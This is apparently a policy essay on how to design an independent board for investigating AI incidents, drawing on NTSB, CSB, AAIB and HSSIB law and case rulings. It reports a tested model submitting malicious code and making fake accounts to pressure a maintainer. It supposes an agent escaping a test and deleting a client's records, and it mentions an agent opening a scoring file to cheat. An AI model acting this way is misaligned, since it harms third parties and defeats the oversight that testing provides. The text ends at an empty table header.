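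The disagreement over membership also affected the debate over subpoena power, which the department had asked Congress to authorise. Miller thought it too early to decide, because the government was still writing rules on compulsory incident reporting, and he feared that subpoenas would make companies less cooperative with officials. Herr replied that a subpoena was an ordinary tool of investigation, and that this board would not use it to punish anyone. Wheeler opposed giving the power to the existing board, because industry members could use it against competitors and officials could use it to regulate indirectly. She thought an independent board should certainly have it. Her position seems right, because a company has reasonable grounds to resist a demand for its confidential records if a competitor's executive will help decide what to ask for.

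Even so, the board's next report, in April 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its cloud email service and that the company's security culture was inadequate. A part-time board without subpoena power can evidently produce a severe report when it gets the information it needs. But Microsoft cooperated, so the case shows little about what happens when a company refuses.

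In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the cyber board, which was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. Biden had asked Congress to make the board permanent, but Congress had not done so. The board therefore existed only by executive order and depended on the administration's support. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked at the hearing whether an executive order could secure the board's independence. Miller preferred a statute because it is written in a more open process. The dismissals suggest that a more basic reason to prefer a statute is that an administration cannot repeal one on its own.

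### Appointing and removing members

A statute protects board members from dismissal less than it seemed to before 2026. The president appoints the NTSB's five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump nevertheless dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who challenged the dismissal in court.

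The Supreme Court considered this kind of protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the ruling. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners the president could legally remove only for cause. The Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will the officers who exercise it. It counted making binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection.

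The ruling directly concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. A board that investigates and recommends has a better argument for protection than an agency that makes rules and prosecutes breaches. But the Court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties", and a subpoena to an AI developer could fit that description. The NTSB also hears pilots' appeals, and the Court treats such decisions as executive too, which is a good reason not to give a new AI board an appeals role.

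Earlier cases had recognised an exception for expert boards without substantial executive power, but that exception came from *Humphrey's*. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would be unlikely to have. The next day, the Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employees' appeals, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The refusal left in place a ruling in favour of her dismissal, although it did not settle the law.

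A drafter can still write that members may be removed only for cause, but should design the board assuming a court will strike the clause out. The Congressional Research Service suggests other checks. Congress can require Senate consent to appointments, a quorum before the board can act, or more than a simple majority for important decisions.

Both having a quorum rule and not having one carry risks. If a five-member board needs three members for a quorum, it can still act after a president dismisses two, but dismissing a third would halt its formal decisions until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Without a quorum rule, a single member loyal to the president might be able to decide everything. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents on the NTSB model, had only one member for more than a year from 2020 and kept working.

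If the board needed four votes out of five to make a decision, the president's party would normally have to win over at least one member from the other side. But if the president left the minority's two seats empty, the board could decide nothing. If the rule instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could decide alone.

One compromise is to require a quorum for findings of cause and recommendations, but let career staff continue collecting evidence and publishing factual reports without one. A president who left the board without a quorum could then delay its conclusions, but the facts could still be published. This depends on the staff keeping their jobs, and *Slaughter* left open how far presidents may dismiss officials below the top level.

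### Money and evidence

A government can also weaken a board by cutting its budget. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding, as it had done repeatedly in Trump's first term. Only Congress can grant such a request, but the board still has to spend time arguing for its survival, and experienced investigators may leave. The NTSB has some protection because it must send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the president, which lets legislators see what it asked for before any White House changes.

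An AI board would need enough money to rerun agents on its own computers, or it would have to ask the developer for help, as METR did at OpenAI. It should also have a reserve for major incidents. Otherwise it might have to request emergency funds from a government whose agency it was investigating.

The board should also be able to issue subpoenas by a vote of its members and ask a court to enforce them, without first getting permission from a regulator or a minister. In the United States, this power may weaken the legal argument for protecting members from dismissal. The power is probably more important than that protection, because the protection is already in doubt and independence is of little use to a board that cannot get evidence.

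### Choosing cases and publishing reports

A board can lose much of its independence if somebody else chooses its cases. Herr recommended clear public criteria for choosing them, which the board would review as technology changed. A minister might reasonably have the power to request an inquiry, since the public may urgently want one, but should not be able to forbid one or choose all of the board's cases.

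The board should also decide when to publish and what to leave out. Regulators and companies can have a fixed period to correct factual errors and identify material that would help an attacker, provided the board makes the final decision. METR's report on OpenAI, which the company could redact, shows why the board should have this control even when the redactions are minor.

National security makes publication harder. Wheeler wanted the cyber board to avoid classified information, partly because requiring security clearances would shrink the already small pool of investigators. Blumenthal doubted that a board could understand some attacks without classified information. An AI board will sometimes face the same choice. It could put secret material in a separate annex and publish enough evidence for readers to judge its main conclusions.

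### Conflicts of interest and self-investigation

Most people who understand the largest AI models have worked for the companies that build them or for the few organisations that test them. A ban on all former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. A more practical rule would require full-time members to give up their jobs and shares in AI companies, and would keep them out of cases involving a recent employer. The NTSB manages a similar shortage of independent experts by letting company engineers help gather facts but excluding them from the analysis.

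Agencies that test AI models can also have conflicts of interest, even if they don't regulate anyone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute investigated the incident itself and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

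The institute was well placed to run that experiment, and the result is useful to anyone who tests models. But somebody also has to ask whether the test should have had internet access at all, and the institute has an obvious interest in the answer. A British AI investigation board inside the institute could not have investigated this incident independently, even though the expertise already there makes it an attractive home for one.

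### Making others answer

Even a fully independent board may have its advice ignored. Blumenthal complained at the hearing that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations were never carried out. When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse, and giving reasons for any refusal. Because the department can refuse, the board does not become a regulator.

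The 90-day response requirement is harder to copy where there is no equivalent of the FAA. Herr pointed out that cybersecurity recommendations may concern many companies and agencies, and suggested requiring the two or three most important federal agencies to respond. An AI statute could also require developers named in a recommendation to reply publicly within the same 90 days. Requiring the board to publish a list of unanswered recommendations would help by making missed deadlines easier to notice.

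### Questions to ask about a draft

A purpose clause that calls the board "independent" settles very little. A reader can learn more by looking for the clauses that answer these questions:

- If the regulator approved the practice that failed, can the board publish that finding without the regulator's consent?
- Can anyone outside the board stop an inquiry or narrow its scope after it has begun?
- If the president or minister dismissed most of the members tomorrow, what work could the staff still do, and who would have to approve the replacements?
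- Would the legislature find out if the government cut the board's budget request?
- If a developer refused to hand over its logs, could the board go to court itself?
- Who would investigate if the incident happened during a government test, or if the board's own experts had helped to design the system?
- Does a named person have to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, in public and with reasons for any refusal?

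## Keeping the board's report out of lawsuits

When an independent board publishes its findings, lawyers for the people harmed in the incident will want to use them in court. A legislature can prevent that use with a report bar, a rule that keeps some or all of the report out of evidence. The United States has a report bar for plane crashes. In England, which has no such bar for air accidents, the Court of Appeal in 2014 allowed a dead man's family to rely on the official accident report when they sued the pilot.

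When the board's report is barred from lawsuits, the facts of the incident can still be proved with other evidence. If the developer's logs show that an AI agent deleted a firm's files at 2.14 a.m., the firm can prove the deletion from the logs, whatever the board wrote, but it cannot quote the board's report as proof.

### The American bar

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used" in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The word "used" extends the bar to a lawyer who never offers the report as evidence but reads its conclusion aloud while questioning a witness.

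The section covers only civil actions for damages. It does not mention criminal trials, the FAA's penalty cases or lawsuits that ask a court to stop a dangerous practice.

The board's regulations, in NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), distinguish between two documents. The "Board accident report" contains the board's determinations, including probable cause, and the statute bars its use in lawsuits. The "factual accident report" contains the results of the investigator's work, and the board interprets the statute as allowing its use in court. After a plane crash, for example, the factual report might record where the wreckage lay and what the flight recorder captured, while the Board report would explain why the plane came down. The definitions were the same in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Definitions*.

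The statute does not clearly support this division, because its wording, "no part of a report of the Board", does not mention factual reports. The aviation law firm Alan Armstrong Law has contrasted this unqualified wording with the board's regulation. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, one side argued that it was relying only on factual findings from an NTSB report, but the federal court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. A new statute should therefore state explicitly that parties may use the factual report, rather than leave this to the board's regulations.

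The regulations also limit what investigators may tell a court. They may describe what they learned first-hand if it is not reasonably available elsewhere, but they may not give expert opinions. In a damages case, they answer written questions or give a deposition (sworn testimony outside court) but never appear at the trial. Each investigator testifies only once about an accident, however many lawsuits follow, and normally only after the factual report is public. Former investigators may appear in court without the board's approval, but they too must keep to the facts. Testimony in criminal cases is also limited to the facts.

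The NTSB says these limits are partly meant to save its staff's time and keep them impartial. It also quotes Congress's 1974 wish to "keep the Board free of the entanglement of such suits". The board relies heavily on its investigators' opinions to decide on a cause, so a court that heard those opinions would in effect be hearing the report. Under the regulation, litigants are to find their expert witnesses elsewhere.

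### The Chemical Safety Board's version

Congress worded the bar differently for the Chemical Safety Board. The board's statute, reproduced in CSB's *Legislative Authority*, bars its "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" from damages suits. This wording refers to kinds of content, so a plain description of a corroded pipe might be usable even if it appeared in the board's final report. But the description might also count as a "finding", a word the clause does not define. The board's regulation, in the version FindLaw publishes, treats the clause as keeping out its investigative reports in general.

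The same statute makes the records the board obtains available to regulators, Congress and the public. A company can ask the board to keep a record confidential by showing that publication would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, but not for data on what it released into the air. An AI statute could copy this arrangement. For example, it might let a developer protect the details of its training methods, but not the logs of what its agent did to other people's systems.

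### Rogers v Hoyle

The question came up in England after a Tiger Moth biplane crashed in Dorset in May 2011. The crash killed the passenger, Orlando Rogers, and seriously injured the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle for negligence, saying he had tried to fly a loop too low and without enough training. Hoyle said he had not been attempting a loop and that the rudder pedals had jammed.

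The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's counterpart to the NTSB's aviation investigators, published its report in June 2012. According to the High Court's judgment in *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), several witnesses told the investigators that they saw the aircraft begin or fly a loop. When the investigators asked Hoyle how to recover from a spin, he left out several crucial steps. The report concluded that the plane had been too low to recover. The family wanted to use all of this as evidence, and Hoyle asked the court to exclude it.

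The air accident regulations did not keep published reports out of court, so Hoyle had to rely on the general law of evidence. He lost in the High Court in 2013 and again in the Court of Appeal in March 2014.

His main argument came from *Hollington v Hewthorn*, a 1943 case that stops a court from treating another court's findings as evidence of the facts. The modern reason for the rule is that a fair trial requires judges to reach their own conclusions from the evidence in front of them. In the High Court, Mr Justice Leggatt held that the rule did not apply to the AAIB's findings. He explained that a judge may use only the evidence the parties present, whereas the AAIB's inspectors also draw on their technical knowledge, their own observations and their experience of other accidents. Their conclusions are therefore expert opinion, which courts have long accepted.

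The Court of Appeal agreed. The House of Lords had treated the findings of Lord Bingham's inquiry into the supervision of the failed bank BCCI as inadmissible, but the Court of Appeal distinguished the AAIB's report because Lord Bingham had been acting more or less as a judge. If the statute creating a board in England says nothing about evidence, a court might therefore admit a report by a panel of engineers but exclude one by a judge who had heard the same witnesses.

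Hoyle also argued that the report broke the court's rules on expert evidence, because it did not name its authors and nobody had asked the court's permission to use it. The Court of Appeal replied that those rules cover only experts instructed for the lawsuit. Sheehan (2014), in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence*, adds that the report's opinions were inadmissible where they needed no expertise, such as a simple choice between two eyewitnesses' accounts. The trial judge should still read the whole report and ignore those parts, because editing them out would rarely be worth the effort.

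Finally, Hoyle asked the court to use its discretion to exclude the report, and on this point the investigators supported him. The Secretary of State for Transport, on the AAIB's behalf, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, intervened. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), they feared that people would tell investigators less if the report could be used as evidence against them. HFW acted for IATA in the case.

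The court did not accept this. Claimants had long used AAIB reports to prepare their cases, with no apparent damage to the AAIB's work. The law firm CMS sets out further reasons, including the cost of litigating without the report and the separate protection the regulations already gave the investigation's underlying records. Lord Justice Clarke thought it hard to justify keeping an "authoritative, independent, prompt and detailed" report from a judge when anybody else could read it. Bevan (2014), in *Rogers and another v Hoyle [2014] EWCA Civ 257* quotes him as adding that most potential claims from civil aviation accidents settle on the basis of AAIB reports.

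The ruling did not make the report decisive. The family still had to prove negligence, and Hoyle could call evidence to contradict the AAIB.

### One lawsuit under both rules

Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test and deletes the client records of Dana Reyes, who keeps accounts for small businesses. She sues the developer for $300,000. An investigation board states in a published factual report that a network route was open, that the agent used it, and that an engineer had not run a scheduled check. In its final report, the board concludes that the open route and a rushed schedule caused the damage, and recommends an automatic check before every test. One of the board's investigators thinks any competent developer would have found the route.

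The table shows what Reyes could use if the AI board had the NTSB's rules or the AAIB's.

| Item | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs | Yes. She can demand them from the developer through the court. | Yes, in the same way. |
| Factual report | Yes, if the court accepts the board's distinction between its two reports. | Yes, including any facts that appear in the final report. |
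| Finding of cause | No. | Yes, as expert opinion, which the judge may reject. |
| Recommendations | No. | Yes, but a recommendation creates no presumption of liability. |
| Investigator's opinion | No. The investigator may give only facts, at one deposition. | Yes, if it appears in the report and draws on expertise. She could also try to summon the investigator. |

Under the American rule, Reyes would need her own expert to explain how the open route led to the deletion. The expert could use the logs and the factual report and reach the same conclusion as the board, but could not cite the board in support. Her lawyer could still read the final report before trial to learn which logs to ask for and which engineer to question.

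Under the English rule, Reyes could present the board's finding and might not need an expert on causation. She would still have to show that the developer had been careless. The investigator's opinion about competent developers would help her show this, which is a good reason for a no-blame board to leave such opinions out of its reports.

The board made its recommendation after learning how the agent escaped, so the recommendation is weak evidence of what a careful developer would have done beforehand. If recommendations could be used against developers in court, the developers' lawyers would have more reason to press the board to weaken them. Lawyers for hacked companies already keep recommendations out of forensic reports for this reason.

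### Do the reasons for a bar hold up?

Keeping investigators out of lawsuits is mainly a reason to limit their testimony. Barring the report might even draw them in. Leggatt argued that if a court cannot read the report, the parties have more reason to summon the people who contributed to it and to demand the investigation's records. The NTSB avoids much of this problem by restricting testimony as well. English courts can admit the report, and Sheehan, who represented the Secretary of State in the appeal, warned that parties might now summon the people who wrote it to defend or explain their opinions.

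If investigators need not answer questions about their opinions, it is unfair to let a claimant present those opinions as evidence, because the developer cannot cross-examine anyone about them. A legislature that lets courts admit the board's finding of cause should therefore let the other side question someone from the board about it, even though this takes staff time. If it wants to spare staff from testifying, it should bar the finding from evidence.

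The risk of too much deference to an official finding depends partly on who decides the case. Leggatt observed that many rules excluding evidence date from a time when juries decided civil cases and people feared that they would give some evidence too much weight. English judges now decide nearly all civil cases without a jury, but American juries still hear damages claims. Jurors may find it hard to set aside a federal safety board's conclusion, especially if they can't see what evidence the board rejected. *Rogers* is therefore a weaker argument against barring the board's report in the United States than it first appears.

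In the Sioux City air crash litigation, the claimants wanted to use the NTSB's report to support their claims, including one for punitive damages (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, Northern District of Illinois, 1991). The defendants General Electric and United evidently thought the report would matter to a jury, since they asked the court to exclude any mention of it.

English courts have disagreed about whether using accident reports in court discourages witnesses. In 2017 the *Ocean Prefect*, a British-registered ship, ran aground twice while entering a port in the United Arab Emirates. Its owners brought an arbitration claim against the charterers over the safety of the port, and the case reached the High Court in 2019. Under the marine regulations then in force, the parts of an accident report that relied on investigators' powers to enter premises and board ships could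 not be used in liability proceedings unless a court allowed it.

Temple Garden Chambers' *Marine Accident Investigation Branch safety report not admissible into arbitration* (2019) reports that Mr Justice Teare refused to admit the branch's report in an arbitration. Captain Andrew Moll, the chief inspector of marine accidents, told the court that using the report, including to cross-examine pilots, would make it harder to have candid conversations with witnesses. One of the chambers' barristers represented the investigators.

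Much of the difference in outcome comes from the wording of the law. The marine regulations required the court to consider the chief inspector's views and any likely harm to future investigations, while the air regulations imposed no such test on published reports. Moll's evidence was a prediction by someone who knew how witnesses behave but also had an interest in protecting his own organisation. The Court of Appeal had somewhat better evidence in *Rogers*, because it covered what had happened while claimants were already using air accident reports. But those years of informal use don't show how witnesses would behave once they knew for certain that a court could admit the report.

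The need for candour is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep a report out of lawsuits. Protecting the interviews themselves, which the next section covers, encourages candour more directly.

### What the bar costs claimants

The main argument against a bar is that claimants have to pay to prove what the board has already worked out. Leggatt noted that the Rogers family could in theory have traced the witnesses and hired experts in every field the AAIB had consulted, but only at substantial cost. No later inquiry could have examined the evidence when it was as fresh. Sarah Stewart, whose firm represented the family, argued that proving every issue in an accident report would be too much for most bereaved families, who often face defendants backed by insurers.

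The problem could be worse with AI. An expert might have to run the same agent many times under the same conditions, which takes computing power and the developer's cooperation. The developer may also have withdrawn the model before the trial.

Reyes's case shows how much the form of the bar matters. If she has a 50% chance of winning $300,000, her claim is worth $150,000 on average before costs. The table compares that with the cost of proving what caused the damage, and does the same for a claimant with a 50% chance of winning $100,000. The figures are invented and leave out other legal costs.

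| What the claimant can use | Cost of proving cause | $300,000 claim | $100,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the logs nor any part of the board's work | $400,000 | Loses $250,000 on average | Loses $350,000 on average |
| Logs and factual report | $90,000 | Gains $60,000 on average | Loses $40,000 on average |
| Logs, factual report and finding of cause | $20,000 | Gains $130,000 on average | Gains $30,000 on average |

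If courts excluded the board's finding of cause but admitted the logs and the factual report, Reyes could sue, though the smaller claimant would probably give up. People with similar losses could share one expert. A legislature could also allow the finding of cause in small claims that a judge hears without a jury, since the argument about juries does not apply to those claims and the argument about cost is strongest there.

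A bar also weakens claimants in settlement negotiations. Both sides can read the board's conclusion, but the developer knows that the claimant will have to pay to prove it again if the case goes to trial.

### Choices for the drafter

It is better to bar the whole final report from lawsuits than only its conclusions, and to require the board to publish a separate factual report that anyone may use. Barring only the conclusions would mean separating them from the facts sentence by sentence, which is difficult. Leggatt gave the example of the AAIB's description of the Tiger Moth's wreckage, which gave the angle of the fuselage and the inference that the plane had been rotating in the same sentence. AI reports will have many such sentences, such as "the agent opened the scoring file to try to cheat", which combines an event in the logs with an interpretation of it.

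The factual report should include the results of the board's own tests, with enough detail for another expert to check them. Otherwise the most expensive evidence might be available only in the final report, which claimants cannot use. If the board reran the agent 500 times and it found the open route in 430 of them, the factual report should give those numbers, and the final report should explain what the board thinks they mean for the cause of the incident.

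Drafters should also be careful about extending the bar to reports that companies write themselves, as American railway law does. The U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using a railway company's statutory accident report in a damages case over the same matter. An AI developer with that protection could put an admission in its official report and stop claimants from quoting it. Claimants should at least still be able to use the underlying emails and logs.

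American law bars the use of the board's report only in civil claims for damages. A prosecutor needs the board's conclusion less than Reyes does, because the state can pay for its own experts, and an untested finding could do more harm in a criminal trial. It therefore makes sense to stop prosecutors from using the final report as evidence of guilt. But accused people should be able to use it in their defence, for instance if the board concluded that a defect in a supplier's software had caused the damage.

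A regulator should have to prove a breach with its own evidence before imposing a fine. But it must remain free to use the report when it makes rules, or the board's recommendations would be pointless. The Chemical Safety Board's statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to answer, within 180 days, each recommendation addressed to it, which it could hardly do without using the report.

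The statute should also mention arbitration, because companies' contracts often send disputes to it. In the *Ocean Prefect* case, the court first had to decide whether an arbitration counted as "judicial proceedings", and held that it did. *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026* (2026), Britain's newer marine rules, usefully define judicial proceedings concerning liability as those in which at least one purpose is "to attribute or apportion liability or blame". The definition covers criminal and civil cases, including proceedings before anyone with legal power to take evidence on oath.

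A bar on admitting the board's report achieves very little if a party's expert can tell the jury that the board agrees. The court in *Olympic Air* prevented this by striking out the parts of the expert's declaration that relied on the report. But experts will read a public report and remember what it says. In the *Ocean Prefect* arbitration, experts on both sides had referred to the accident report, according to the UK P&I Club's *QCR Summer 2020* (2020). A workable rule would let experts read the board's report for background, but require them to base their opinions on evidence the court can examine and forbid them to cite the board's conclusion.

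The American statute does not let judges lift the bar on using reports in lawsuits. That makes the rule predictable but could be harsh on a claimant whose evidence has disappeared. The British marine rule that applied to the *Ocean Prefect* was more flexible, but the investigators needed a lawyer and evidence from their chief inspector to resist a single request. If judges can lift the bar whenever justice seems to require it, the board may spend a lot of time in court over its reports.

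A narrow exception would limit this. The judge could admit a finding if the evidence behind it no longer exists, the claimant was not responsible for losing it, and nobody can reproduce the analysis at a reasonable cost. If a developer had deleted the only copy of the agent, for example, Reyes could use the board's finding about how it escaped. The developer should then be able to question someone from the board about that finding, even if the statute normally prevents such questioning.

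## Protecting what witnesses and companies tell the board

Barring the board's report from lawsuits does little to protect the engineer who skipped the check before an agent deleted Dana Reyes's records. Reyes's lawyer, the police or the engineer's employer could still demand the recording of his interview with the board. A safe space prevents this by limiting what the board may do with what people tell it and who can force the board to hand it over.

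Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* (2022) sets out detailed, modern rules for protecting information given to HSSIB, England's health investigator. These rules are a useful starting point for an AI board, but copying some of them unchanged would cause problems.

### Who has to answer

An HSSIB investigator can require anyone, by written notice, to attend an interview or hand over documents or equipment. The investigator must reasonably believe that this is necessary for the investigation, and the notice must explain why. It is an offence, punishable by a fine, to ignore the notice without a reasonable excuse or to give HSSIB information that one knows or suspects to be false in an important respect.

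However, people may withhold anything that might incriminate them. If skipping a safety check could be a crime, a law written this way would let an engineer refuse to say whether he had skipped it.

Under use immunity, the engineer would have to answer, but prosecutors could not use his answer as evidence against him. Suppose he tells the board that a colleague had sent him a message warning about the open route. Under basic use immunity, prosecutors could not quote the interview, but they could look for the message. Under a wider form, derivative-use immunity, they could not use the message against him unless they had found it independently of the interview.

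In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that the government can override a witness's constitutional right against self-incrimination only if it bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. Prosecutors then have to show that their evidence came from an independent source. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so Congress could compel a developer to produce its logs without offering any immunity.

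Use immunity suits an AI board better than a right to refuse. The board mostly needs people to explain what they knew and why they acted as they did, and an engineer worried about prosecution would refuse to answer those questions. Use immunity makes a later prosecution harder, though less so if the board keeps its interviews away from prosecutors from the start.

The English wording also lets any "person" withhold incriminating documents as well as answers, and in English statutes that word normally includes companies. An AI developer might use the same wording to withhold its own logs. HSSIB's investigators can often get around such a refusal because they may also enter premises and copy or seize documents, and that power has no exception for incriminating material. But the power covers only premises in England, so it would be little help against a developer in California. An AI statute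 that includes a right to refuse should therefore limit it to individuals.

### What becomes protected, and who can get it

The law protects anything HSSIB holds for its investigations that relates to a patient safety incident and is not already lawfully public. This includes a nurse's interview and a copy of a hospital's maintenance record, even if HSSIB never investigates the incident. Current and former HSSIB staff commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly disclose protected material when they know or suspect that the law forbids it. People who pass on protected material from a draft report without a reasonable excuse commit the same offence. Other public bodies cannot use their legal powers, except for some devolved ones, to demand or seize the material from HSSIB.

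The exceptions are mainly in *Health and Care Act 2022, Schedule 14*. HSSIB may share material when its investigation requires it, when somebody has obstructed the investigation, lied to it or leaked from it, or when there is a serious and continuing danger. Anyone else who wants material disclosed has to apply to the High Court. A judge may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh both the risk of deterring future witnesses and any harm to efforts to improve patient safety. HSSIB may argue its side before the judge decides.

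Ministers can add exceptions by regulation, for example for a type of equipment, but not for a particular incident. This stops a health secretary from opening the files on a single embarrassing case. An AI statute should have the same limit if it gives ministers such a power at all.

There was a long argument over whether to exempt coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, from the ban on disclosure. The government first intended to do so, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*. The MDU, which defends doctors in legal cases, campaigned against the exemption. NHS Providers (2022), which represents health service employers, listed five amendments on disclosure in one February briefing. The case for an exemption is reasonable, because coroners have a legal duty to establish how someone died and might otherwise have to repeat the interviews.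 But inquests are normally held in public, so a doctor's statement to investigators could soon have reached the newspapers and the family's lawyers. The final Act gives coroners no exemption, and they must apply to the High Court like anybody else.

Air accident investigators had already been to court over whether they must disclose evidence. A coroner in Norfolk, investigating four deaths in a helicopter crash, ordered the release of the cockpit voice recording and imposed a fine when she did not get it. In *Secretary of State v HM Senior Coroner for Norfolk and Another* (2016), the High Court ruled against her.

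### Aviation's balancing test

The Norfolk ruling rested on paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigations. Instead of protecting everything the investigators hold, as HSSIB's law does, the paragraph lists kinds of record. The 2010 edition covers:

- statements people make to the investigators
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
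- medical or private information
- cockpit voice and image recordings, and air traffic control recordings
- opinions expressed in the analysis of information

Wreckage is not on the list. A country may release a listed record for other purposes only if its judicial authority decides that disclosure outweighs the "adverse domestic and international impact" on the investigation or future ones. Investigators may include parts of these records in their published report only if those parts are relevant to the analysis.

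After its 2013 assembly called for stronger protection, ICAO developed an appendix on applying this test. If somebody wants a record for a court case, the authority must first be satisfied that a material fact cannot be established without it. It then considers factors such as why the record was made, whether the person concerned consents, whether removing names would help, and whether there are signs of gross negligence or criminal intent. The appendix also covers recording each decision, a practice worth copying because it lets later applicants and judges see how earlier cases turned out.

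The test is not meant to obstruct justice, according to training slides on SKYbrary (2020). The slides also list worldwide implementation of one audit requirement, a law against disclosing cockpit recordings for other purposes, as 48.91%. Despite international agreement on the principle, some countries have evidently not legislated for it.

### The Shoreham ruling

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during a stunt at the Shoreham air show in southern England, killing 11 people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police took about 330 statements and also asked for material held by the AAIB: its investigators' interviews with Hill, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of later tests. AAIB's *Shoreham High Court Judgment* explains that the transport secretary left the decision to the court. The pilots' union opposed the request.

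In the High Court case *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), Mr Justice Singh refused to release the interviews and thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release any statement made to the AAIB. Releasing statements would discourage people from speaking openly after later accidents. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel answers and had no clear practice of cautioning people beforehand, as the police must. The police could interview Hill themselves and apparently already had.

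This gave Hill much of the benefit of use immunity, but he could not be sure of it until a judge had weighed the competing interests. An engineer deciding how frankly to answer an AI board would have more confidence in an express rule.

The court did release the film, which was valuable evidence of what had happened during the flight. Aircraft operators normally have a legal duty to carry recorders, but these cameras were optional and were there for leisure and private commercial reasons. Hill seems to have intended the film for a broadcast. Singh therefore doubted that releasing it would discourage other pilots from fitting cameras. The police could share the film only with their experts, prosecutors and any defendants, and had to return it after the criminal case.

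The court refused to hand over reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition, for reasons it gave only to the parties. The police had already dropped their requests for speed calculations and a laboratory report. Singh agreed with their decision, because the police could investigate the same matters themselves and the AAIB was going to publish the relevant reports.

The jury at Hill's trial watched the film in open court and acquitted him of manslaughter in March 2019. The coroner investigating the 11 deaths then asked for the film, with Hill's support, according to Stewarts' *What constitutes protected material in an air accident investigation*. The High Court refused the request in 2022. 1 Crown Office Row's *High Court ruling on Shoreham air crash* (2022) reports that the court found no credible evidence that the AAIB's inquiry had been incomplete or flawed, and so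 no public interest in the coroner repeating its investigation. The police had kept copies of the film, which they accepted was a serious breach of the 2016 order, according to the judgment published by the National Archives.

The second refusal appears to have protected nothing, since the film had already been shown in public and the pilot wanted the coroner to have it. HSSIB's definition might avoid this result because it excludes material already lawfully available to the public. An AI statute should explicitly end protection for anything a court has allowed to be shown in open session.

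### The Carroll-Byrne ruling

In March 2015 an Air Canada flight landing at Halifax in snow hit the ground about 740 feet short of the runway. Twenty-five people were taken to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, the pilots, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others, and Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording. Canada's Transportation Safety Board had the only copy, because it had downloaded the data and erased the recorder before returning it to the aircraft's owner.

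Canadian law protects such recordings unless a court or coroner decides that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the protection. The pilots could not remember some crucial details when the lawyers questioned them. Airbus wanted to know, for example, whether they had noticed the aircraft leaving its planned descent path and whether they could see enough to continue the landing. A judge listened to the recording in private. The board showed that other evidence could fill some of the gaps, but the judge found that only the recording could fill the important ones. He released it to the parties under strict confidentiality conditions.

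The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his decision by seven votes to two in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). Justice Kasirer wrote that non-disclosure is the starting point, and that whoever wants the recording must show that it is necessary as well as relevant. He accepted that pilots might speak less freely if courts often released recordings, but warned against overemphasising this risk.

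The board also suggested that pilots might erase recordings to keep them out of court. Kasirer rejected this argument for protecting the recordings because the law should not reward a threat to break it. He also found it implausible that professional pilots would deliberately endanger aircraft. AI developers may similarly warn that they will stop recording their agents' reasoning if claimants can obtain it. Requiring developers to keep these records would be a better response than shielding the records from claimants.

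Justice Côté, dissenting, largely agreed with the majority's version of the test but thought the judge had misapplied it. In her view, he had wrongly given weight to the case being a class action and had released the recording because it would make the evidence more complete. She would have sent the request to a different judge.

Canadian law forbids the use of a recording in disciplinary proceedings against pilots, even after a court releases it. An AI statute could likewise bar employers from using engineers' compelled answers to discipline them, since an engineer may fear dismissal more than prosecution.

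### Sorting the evidence in an AI case

In both countries, the courts released recordings made before the investigation began, but the English court refused to release what the pilot later told investigators. The same distinction works fairly well for AI. The law should protect what people say because the board asked them, but still let courts and regulators obtain records that would have existed without the board.

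| AI evidence | Nearest aviation equivalent | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
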